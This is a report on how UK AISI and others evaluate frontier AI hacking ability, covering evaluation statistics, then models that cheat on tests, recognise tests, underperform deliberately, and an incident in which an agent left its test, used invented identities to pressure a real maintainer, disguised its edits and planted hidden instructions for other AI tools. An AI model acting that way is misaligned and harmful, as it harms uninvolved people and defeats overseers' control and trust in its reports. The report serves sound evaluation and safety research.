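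The institute reported that both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier ranges. This was visible only in the transcripts, because the score records just whether the model got the password hash. The finding makes the test more valuable, because a model that merely repeated known techniques would be easier to defend against.

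Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that he had expected the Zero Energy range to last much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK’s hardest AI hacking test* (2026). The two strongest models saturated it the first time anyone used it, so testers can still compare them by time and cost, but not by success rate. The institute has not yet tested other companies' models on the range, so the results do not show that OpenAI's models are the best at this kind of attack.

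The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, because the testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The results still support a conclusion about the models' underlying ability, but they do not show that any customer could use the public version to break into a company. They are more relevant to the approved security professionals who get a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses less often, and to anyone who finds a way around the safeguards.

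Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff monitoring for intruders. The models could therefore find a route and follow it to the end, but the test cannot show whether staff would have noticed them. GPT-6.2 Astra was active for a median of more than 15 hours, and GPT-6 Astra for a median of almost two days. That would give an alert security team a fair chance to intervene, though the chance would be smaller at a company with nobody on duty at the weekend.

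The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a larger network has more ways in but also takes more work to navigate. The result therefore applies best to small companies that run their own Windows servers, and UK AISI considers a network without cloud services unusual today. The models' goal was only to recover an administrator's password hash. The hash gives an attacker great power over the research systems, but the institute did not test whether the models could then steal data or cause damage.

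Some Windows defences were weaker than they could have been. The testers turned off Credential Guard, a feature that isolates login secrets, because it did not work well with their simulation of the machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The finding that the models could attack a reasonably well-protected network still holds, but the test does not show that a fully updated network with every standard defence would have been as easy to attack.

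The setup error weakened the test more. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over an outward-facing machine. They still had no passwords, but the institute concluded that they had in effect started inside the network. The test therefore provides little evidence of whether they could have broken in from outside. It is still good evidence that they could take control once inside, and many real attackers get inside by tricking an employee. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is probably still valid too, since Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

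The error also shows that reviewing a network's design is not enough, because a sound design can still be built incorrectly. In July 2026 UK AISI had used frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations, and it could run a similar search on each range before a test. The next version of Zero Energy will have separate tests for an attacker outside the network and one who already has a foothold in it.

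UK AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could improve them. The institute accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol, too, might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

The institute also concluded that its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's highest level. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. The evidence that the models worked from a goal alone is strong, and none of the limitations weakens it. It is less certain that the target was hardened, given the router error and the missing Windows defences. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved none of the "elite" challenges in its test, where models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Finding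 such flaws is a different skill from taking over a simulated network, so the two results are compatible, but Irregular's result is a reason not to assume that the models can defeat any well-defended target.

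## How much a score varies with chance, compute and grader

GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network in all twelve of its runs, but the fastest run took about a third of the median time. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so two runs of the same test can diverge early and end differently. A score also depends on which tasks the testers chose, the scaffold, the computing budget and the grader. An institute that repeats its own test exactly will see only the random variation between runs, so it can get the same score every time and still be wrong about what the model can do.

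### Chance

Suppose an institute gives a model *n* tasks, runs each one *k* times, and reports the average. If it started again with *n* new tasks of the same kind, the average would come out differently, with a variance of

σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nk*)

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks, which is large when the model almost always solves some tasks and almost always fails others. The variance between runs of one task is σ_w², which is large when the model solves a task on one run and fails it on the next. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but repeating the same tasks shrinks only the σ_w² term. The square root of the total is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the score and the model's true average.

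Suppose a model scores 60% on a test of 50 tasks, with a between-task variance σ_b² of 0.16 and a within-task variance σ_w² of 0.08. One run per task gives the score a variance of 0.16/50 + 0.08/50 = 0.0048, or a standard error of 6.9 percentage points. Ten runs per task give a variance of 0.16/50 + 0.08/500 = 0.00336, or a standard error of 5.8 points. Ten times as many runs therefore reduce the standard error by only about one point, and even unlimited runs would only bring it down to 5.7 points.

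| Design | Total runs | Standard error for new tasks of the same kind | Standard error for the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one run each | 50 | 6.9 points | 4.0 points |
| 50 tasks, ten runs each | 500 | 5.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 500 | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |

If the institute repeats the ten-run test a month later on the same 50 tasks, the score will vary by only about 1.3 points. But another 50 tasks of the same kind could easily give 50% or 70%, so a repeatable score may not generalise to new tasks.

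*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An institute that warns the public about cyberattacks is nearly always making a claim about generalized accuracy, so it should report the error for that measure, which is larger. Even that error covers only tasks like those in the test, and real company networks may be quite different.

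The balance between σ_b² and σ_w² varies from test to test. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the publication, compares two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set had word problems about small tables of data, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently across runs, but their performance varied more between table questions than between logic questions. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic set, and extra questions would help more with the table set. An institute that runs every task once can't separate the two variances, so it can't tell whether extra runs or extra questions would help more.

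A small number of runs leaves more uncertainty about a model's success rate than it seems to. If a model succeeds in ten runs out of ten, its true success rate could be as low as 74%, because a model with that rate would succeed in all ten about 5% of the time. Likewise, a model that fails all ten runs could have a true success rate of 26%, which would be alarming in a hacking tool. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and a newer version completed it in six. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, the newer one would beat the older one by three or more completions about one time in eight.

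A simulated network also counts as a single task, however often the institute runs it. Repeated runs on The Last Ones can give a precise estimate of a model's success rate on that network, but no estimate of σ_b², the variation between networks.

### Agents and their scaffolds

The formula suggests spending money on new tasks before repeats. For agents, however, new tasks only help up to a point, as Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found when they analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. They calculated how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between models. For a test with *n* tasks and *s* scaffolds, this reliability is

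σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MT²/*n* + σ_MS²/*s* + σ_e²/(*ns*))

σ_M² is the variance from lasting differences between models. σ_MT² is the variance that arises because some models suit particular tasks, σ_MS² is the equivalent for scaffolds, and σ_e² is the remaining noise. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking of models would stay the same under new tasks and scaffolds, and 0 means that the ranking is all noise.

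As the number of tasks *n* grows, the terms divided by *n* shrink toward zero, but σ_MS²/*s* remains. If σ_MS² equals σ_M², a test with one scaffold can't exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it has. A second scaffold raises the limit to 0.67. In the benchmarks Hardy and colleagues studied, adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.1, because testers had typically tried only two or three scaffolds.

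Rankings of complete systems (a model with a particular scaffold) had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84. An institute can therefore be confident that model A beats model B in the institute's own scaffold but have little basis for saying that A is more capable. Previous research on agent reliability mostly examined whether one agent behaves consistently when testers repeat or reword a task, and an agent can pass that check even if its rank depends heavily on its scaffold.

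Hardy and colleagues also found that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. Spreading tasks this way is less useful to an institute that wants to know only about hacking. Their method treats scaffolds as a random sample, whereas a capable attacker would look for the best one. For dangerous abilities, the highest score across several scaffolds is probably more relevant than the average.

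### Computing budget

An agent works until it solves the task, gives up or runs out of tokens, and the testers set the token limit. In July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported the effect of raising this limit. The full paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same scaffold. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the software summarised earlier work when the text grew too long for it to process.

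| Benchmark | Subject | Usual maximum (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Software tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
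| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. UK AISI found that performance on them was about 25% higher with 10 million tokens than with 1 million. HealthBench's usual budget is small, but the models stopped improving within it. The institute suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program it has written. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the researchers used only twelve problems and the models varied widely.

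Hacking tests fit this explanation because an agent can usually see whether an attack has worked. McFadyen and colleagues added results from the institute's 71 short hacking tasks, which ten models had attempted with up to 50 million tokens each. All ten were still improving at that limit. About 8% of the tasks were solved only by models with at least 10 million tokens, and no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

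UK AISI often summarises hacking ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the strongest models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. A government that saw only the lower estimate would have badly underestimated these models.

The budget has such a large effect because longer tasks need more tokens. Across the institute's hacking tasks and a set of software tasks from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an agent may fail one of them only because it ran out of tokens.

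The token budget can also distort comparisons between years. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the institute had estimated that time horizons for hacking had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released in the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If that ratio held for the whole period, the doubling time would be about three months. Newer models gain more from a large budget, so testing every model with the same small budget makes progress look slower than it is, while raising the limit only for the newest models would make it look too fast. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range, which means retesting the older ones.

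The institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, but this estimate might be larger or smaller at another token budget if extra tokens improve one group's scores more than the other's.

Matching the total number of tokens is still not enough, because testers can spend them on one long attempt or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average success rate was 42% when a model spent its whole budget on one attempt, and 61% when the researchers split the same budget into ten attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. On FrontierMath the two figures were 63% and 65%, and some of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts. An institute therefore has to publish its rules for attempts as well as the budget.

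Scores can stop rising as the token budget grows. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports diminishing returns and a plateau in every period of model releases it examined. By contrast, UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau among seven models in its simulated networks, where each tenfold increase in tokens brought a similar gain. In later data from The Last Ones, two of five models leveled off. The weakest apparently could not go further, and Mythos Preview had little left to gain. An institute can't assume either pattern in advance, so it has to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising, or state that the score was still rising when testing ended.

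Cost only partly justifies low token limits. In March 2026 UK AISI put the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at about $10. At that price, five runs of each of the 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which even a small institute could afford. The cost rises quickly with larger simulations, more models and several scaffolds. The July study used only one simple scaffold, so it probably underestimates what a determined attacker could achieve with the same number of tokens.

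UK AISI now tests frontier models at several compute budgets and reports how their results change. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more compute no longer helps a model complete harder tasks, and to predict results at large budgets from runs at small ones. Such predictions would save money but would be least certain for new models, which may use tokens differently from their predecessors.

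### Graders

A program can check whether an agent recovered the right password, but it can't judge whether a page of laboratory advice would help a beginner. Institutes increasingly use a second language model, often called an *autograder*, to grade such answers. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool from the research organisation RAND, note that autograders can agree with human graders nearly as well as human graders agree with each other, but that their known faults include sensitivity to the wording of the instructions and a preference for long answers or their own output.

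A fairly accurate grader can still distort a score. Suppose a grader passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, its score will be about 61%, because the errors nearly cancel. If it answers 20% correctly, its score will be 27%. Running the test again won't reveal the problem, since the grader will make the same kinds of error. An institute therefore can't validate a grader on easy questions and assume that its scores will be as accurate on hard ones.

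Lenient grading also inflates scores more when a model gets many attempts. If each wrong answer has a 2% chance of passing, and the errors are independent, a model that submits ten wrong answers has an 18% chance of getting at least one through. McFadyen and colleagues used a small, older model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the two benchmarks where multiple attempts raised scores most. They checked whether unreliable grading explained those gains and concluded that it did not.

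Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, offer a more general way to check graders. Their statistical framework, developed at UK AISI, estimates the effects of the model and the grader together. In its basic form, the score of an answer depends on

β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

The analyst codes the human grader as −1 and the autograder as +1, and the two tested models the same way. If β₁ is clearly negative, the autograder is stricter than the human. The sign of β₂ shows which model is better after allowing for that strictness. An institute can therefore check its grader with the same data it uses to evaluate the models, if people also grade some of the answers.

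To check whether autograders favour certain models, the analyst adds a second autograder from another developer and a separate term for each pairing of grader and model. In an example with simulated scores, each autograder seemed to favour the model from its own family, but the margins of error overlapped. Dubois and colleagues concluded that they would need more data for a firm answer. Institutes probably have the same problem when they have only a hundred or so human grades.

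The framework also separates a grader's consistent bias from inconsistency. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between graders, is low in both cases. In another simulated example, alpha fell below zero, which suggests serious disagreement, but most of that disagreement disappeared after the researchers removed each grader's average strictness. An institute can correct for a grader that is always stricter than people, but not for one whose strictness varies at random.

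All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how accurate UK AISI's own graders are. They also treat human grades as ground truth. That is reasonable for general knowledge, but few people can judge advice about a biological weapon, and those few may disagree. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* advises evaluators to check an autograder on the task it will grade. A reader of an audit should therefore look for the autograder's error rate on that task, the number of answers people graded, and the qualifications of those people.

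The uncertainty reported for the final score should include uncertainty about the grader. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, software that corrects confidence intervals for the errors of AI judges in small evaluations. The paper describes the current norm as either reporting no uncertainty or running statistics directly on raw AI grades.

### Hierarchical models

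An institute with few tasks in each area can use a *hierarchical model*, which estimates all the areas together and uses the results from each to inform the estimates for the others. UK AISI's version is HiBayES, a free software package designed for evaluations with 20 or fewer results. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), who designed it, argue in *HiBayES* that common methods such as the t-test become unreliable with so little data. Those methods also usually require testers to average repeated runs first, which discards information about how consistent the AI model was.

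The borrowing changes an estimate most when an area has few tasks. As a simplified example, suppose a model averages 50% across many areas of hacking, and its true scores in different areas typically differ from that average by about 15 points. In one area it solves four tasks out of five, or 80%. The hierarchical estimate gives that result a weight of about a third and comes out near 60%. If the model had solved 40 tasks out of 50, the weight would be over four-fifths and the estimate about 75%.

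This correction is usually sensible, because an extreme score on five tasks is often luck. But it assumes the areas resemble one another. If the model had one unusual and dangerous skill, the estimate would understate it until the institute ran more tasks. Analysts also have to choose a plausible form for the data, state their initial assumptions, and check that the calculation worked. Luettgau and colleagues rate these checks as difficult.

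The method is most helpful near a danger threshold. Luettgau and colleagues point out that if a company sets a limit of 25% correct answers, it makes little sense to call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky. HiBayES gives the probability that the model's true performance is above the limit. In the earlier example of ten runs on each of 50 tasks, a score of 60% with an error of 5.8 points would mean about an 80% chance that the true figure is above 55%, if the institute had no prior reason to expect a particular score. Officials would still have to decide what probability is high enough to act on.

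NIST AI 800-3 recommends a closely related method, the generalised linear mixed model. Keller and colleagues tried it on results from 22 frontier models and three public benchmarks. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simple averages but had narrower margins of error. The extra precision depends on further assumptions about the data, only some of which analysts can test. The method also estimates how hard each question is. On a set of difficult science questions, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels, much as Irregular's labels did not predict GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

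The institutes have been slower to use these methods in published audits than their researchers have been to develop them. The headline results for Mythos Preview and Zero Energy were simple counts, averages and medians. That is reasonable for repeated runs on one network, where a hierarchical model would have no other tasks to draw information from. It is harder to defend when an institute reports an average over dozens of tasks. The July study of computing budgets used regression models to separate the effects of task difficulty and model generation, which shows that the institute can do this kind of analysis when it has time.

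### Stopping rules

Most evaluations run every task the same number of times, even when the result is already clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a UK AISI tool that can stop testing early. After each batch of runs, it calculates a range that should contain the model's true performance with 97% probability. It stops repeating a task, or testing a whole group of tasks, when the range is narrower than a width the evaluator sets, such as five points. It can also stop when more runs no longer narrow the range.

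When a model fails every time, the range quickly narrows around zero, which could end the test just before a rare success. If estimated performance falls below 1%, optstop therefore treats the range as five times wider than it is and tests for longer.

Pilditch tested the tool on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, each with about 200 questions and ten runs per question. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. The early scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. However, the tests used only written questions from public benchmarks, and the models were well behind the frontier by the time the paper appeared. None of the nine combinations scored low enough to trigger the tool's protection for rare successes, which Pilditch tested separately.

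The tool assumes that the tasks within a group are interchangeable and arrive in random order. If the easy ones come first, the tool may stop before the model reaches the hard ones. Inspect can shuffle the tasks but doesn't by default. The stated probability can also be too high. In a simulation of pass-or-fail tasks, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. An institute that needs a reliable margin of error near a danger threshold should not rely on the tool's range alone.

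Stopping early is less suited to small sets of hard tasks. By the variance formula, a 97% range only five points wide would require about 1,800 tasks like those in the worked example, with one run each. An institute with 50 tasks would have to accept a wider range or rely on the second stopping rule. Stopping early also doesn't lengthen any single run, so it can't fix a budget that is too small for the task, though the money saved could pay for longer runs elsewhere.

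UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* advises evaluators to try the tool on finished tests, then alongside a full run, before letting it stop any run. The institute describes its own use of the tool as "exploring".

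## Models that cheat, recognise tests or act outside them

Extra runs and better statistics make a score more precise, but they can't show whether the model did the task the testers intended. The model may take a shortcut to the answer, recognise the test and behave differently, or act outside the test and affect people who aren't involved in it.

### Cheating

UK AISI's July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, looked for cheating in five models' attempts at hacking exercises. It defines cheating as an action that is outside a task's scope or against its rules, and that gets the model to its goal by a route the task should not allow.

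In these exercises, a model has to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated system. It may hack only certain systems and must follow certain rules. The testers did not prompt any model to cheat. Another language model read each run's reasoning and actions and marked any cheating. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many cases it missed by comparing its findings with cases people had identified. It may still have missed some, so the results are minimum rates of cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives these rates for 475 runs of each model.

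| Model | Developer | Share of runs with attempted cheating | Approximate number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 37 |

If the runs were independent, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview is probably too large to be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could easily be. UK AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how much it cheats, and concluded that how a company trains a model has a large influence on cheating. Five models from two companies are weak evidence for that explanation, although it is plausible.

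Some models searched the internet for a published solution. Others attacked machines that were not the target, including the one they were running on, or probed the evaluation software in case it leaked the answer. A model sometimes tried several of these in one run.

When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often mentioned the action but said it was permitted. UK AISI accepts that this may have been a genuine misunderstanding, and the rules of a hacking exercise are easy to misread. The reason makes no difference to the score, because a model that copies a solution after misreading the rules still hasn't shown that it could find one.

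The models' written reasoning was not much more helpful. Many models wrote nothing about the cheating step. Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any at that point. In other runs, a model wrote about whether an action would count as cheating and then took it. Testers therefore have to check what a model did rather than rely on its own account.

The American centre found the same problem when it searched the logs of its past agent tests with a language-model tool it had built, as Hamin and Edelman describe in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. According to NIST, agents used published solutions in some cases and gamed the grading in others, and people confirmed each successful case of cheating. The centre had collected the logs for other purposes, and the models and number of runs varied between benchmarks, so its results can't be compared with the British rates.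 But since both institutes found cheating, it is unlikely to be peculiar to one institute's exercises.

The British study counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked, and did not compare scores with and without the cheating runs. In an invented example, a model appears to succeed in 200 of 475 runs, or 42%, but reviewers find that 30 of the successes relied on a forbidden shortcut. Counting those 30 as failures lowers the score to 36%. Leaving them out gives 170 out of 445, or 38%. The 36% is a minimum, because the model might have solved some of the 30 tasks if the shortcut had not been there. The 38% assumes that it would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is probably too optimistic, since a model may be more likely to cheat on a task it can't solve. Runs in which the model tried to cheat, failed, and then solved the task properly should still count as successes.

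*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a completed task as a lower bound on what a model can do. This inference holds only if the testers know how the model completed the task.

UK AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated the results. It can't be certain, because successful cheating goes unnoticed. The review also takes time, which is scarce before a release. At worst, cheating can make a result useless, and UK AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

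### Recognising the test

Test environments contain clues that real ones don't. In April 2026, UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform and tried to hide where the agent was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

The simplest way to measure recognition is to count how often a model writes that it may be in a test. OpenAI also tracks "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. Both measures miss a model that recognises the test without writing so. The website Failure First lists a rate of about 29% for this unwritten awareness in its summary of Anthropic's system card (a developer's published document about a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview. The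 figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because a model can suspect a test without thinking about its grade.

A model that recognises a test can look better behaved than it is. In April 2026, UK AISI tested whether Claude models would sabotage AI safety research. In one version, a model took over work in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of these cases and the other models in 0% to 4%, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*. The testers warned that the models might have recognised the test, in which case the true rates could be higher. They also measured whether the models noticed that they had not written the earlier text, since that would be a strong hint that the situation was staged.

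A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an institute runs 100 scenarios and the model behaves well in all of them. If the model took every scenario to be real, its true rate of bad behaviour is unlikely to be above about 3%. If it recognised 80 of them as tests, only the other 20 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and 20 clean runs are compatible with a rate as high as 14%. The 14% figure also assumes that the testers know which 20 scenarios the model took to be real. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

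A model that recognises a capability test could also fail it on purpose. In late 2025, UK AISI tried ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance, but the testers using them could not reliably tell which models were doing so.

Institutes check how realistic their tests are mainly by reading what models write about their surroundings. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains that when UK AISI recreated a real incident in a simulation in autumn 2026, it left GPT-6 Astra out of the results because the model recognised the simulation too often. This was better than publishing a result nobody could interpret. But if newer models are generally better at spotting simulations, the models that governments most want to know about will be the first to be excluded from such experiments.

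### The incident of July 2026

The event that UK AISI recreated began as a routine cyber evaluation. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's transcript within minutes, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later. They found the agent had submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within about an hour of the alert, they had stopped the runs and isolated the machines.

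The agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, was looking for a way into a simulated network. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people and left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. The maintainer refused the change. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

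The evaluation compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). However, the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public view. Some of the ten runs might have stayed within bounds if an earlier agent had not left these things behind, so the rates are weak evidence of how often either model would take unsanctioned actions on its own.

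Several of the institute's own choices contributed. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block hacking, and had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but nobody told them what they were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no permitted solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed.

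UK AISI had already had a warning, described in its cheating study, which was published four days before the first of these actions. Testers had accidentally made a hacking task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system, setting off a security alert. The institute then further secured its own systems. In August it acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider whether giving more capable models open internet access was still an acceptable risk.

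The software developer Simon Willison was most surprised that the agents had no network restrictions at all. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said detection after the fact would not be enough. Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the power of the companies' models. That seems unlikely, since a government body disclosed the incident and the disclosure embarrassed it.

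The institute promised three changes before it resumed the cyber tests it had paused. Staff would have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. Real-time monitoring would be able to flag or block an action. Test designers would assume that a capable model might go beyond its task, and would check that the intended solution worked. With support from the NCSC, the AI Security Institute had completed the first phase of this work by 1 October. Checking that a task is solvable probably takes the least work of these measures, and it addresses a fault present both in July and in the earlier warning.

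### The inquiry into causes

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if the testers had invented them. If it really believed they were part of the exercise, better labelling might have prevented the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues, all at UK AISI, set out to test this.

They took the software's summary of the agent's earlier work from just before the malicious submission and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Then they either let the model continue, using a tool to simulate responses from the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

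When the researchers added about four statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 added statements. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers note that such an instruction would normally come in the prompt, where a model might give it more weight.

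Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic. Still, an institute that assessed Mythos 5 by interviewing it would have reached a much more reassuring conclusion than one that watched it work.

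The researchers call the likely cause "motivated reasoning", in which a model reasons towards the conclusion that lets it continue. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. Every one pointed towards the maintainer being simulated. This consistency is the strongest evidence for motivated reasoning, because careless mistakes would probably point both ways. It is not quite conclusive, because a model that encountered mostly simulated exercises in training could also lean towards that answer out of habit.

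Whatever the cause, it makes monitoring harder. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed another Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's new monitors, which block actions during a run, reliably caught such behaviour. UK AISI's new live monitoring should likewise give more weight to what an agent does than to its explanation.

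### Incidents at the developers

OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents that summer in which agents left a cyber evaluation and attacked real systems. OpenAI reported the break-in at Hugging Face and another incident at Irregular, the testing company. The causes differed from those at UK AISI.

| Tests run by | Why agents had internet access | What the testers told them | Most serious known result |
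|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Deliberate choice | Which networks to attack, but not how they could use the internet | Failed attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project |
| Anthropic | Misconfiguration | That they had no internet access | Malicious package that 15 systems installed, giving access to a security vendor's database |
| Irregular, on OpenAI's models | Misconfiguration | That they had no internet access | Break-in at a real website that shared a fictional target's name |

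The agents in the last two rows had more reason to mistake the internet for a simulation, because the testers had told them something false. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models. It later decided it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. When the company showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of output from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the output came from a real system.

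Anthropic's experience also shows how easily testers can overlook such incidents. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search left out some transcripts of agents that also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which was not discovered until August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. UK AISI promised to audit its own past evaluations, and will need complete records of which agents had internet access.

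Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for urgent discussion of standards for internet access in pre-release tests. Common standards would help, but restrictions can fail. Cerrudo's *OpenAI AI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions via DNS* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused tool-using work with its most capable models in September after an agent got round its internet limits.

### Safety and realism

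Before the incident, UK AISI had been making its tests more realistic. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that public hacking challenges were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly, so the institute was building its own networks with varied operating systems and defensive tools. Open internet access made the tests even more realistic, but it also allowed an agent to harm someone.

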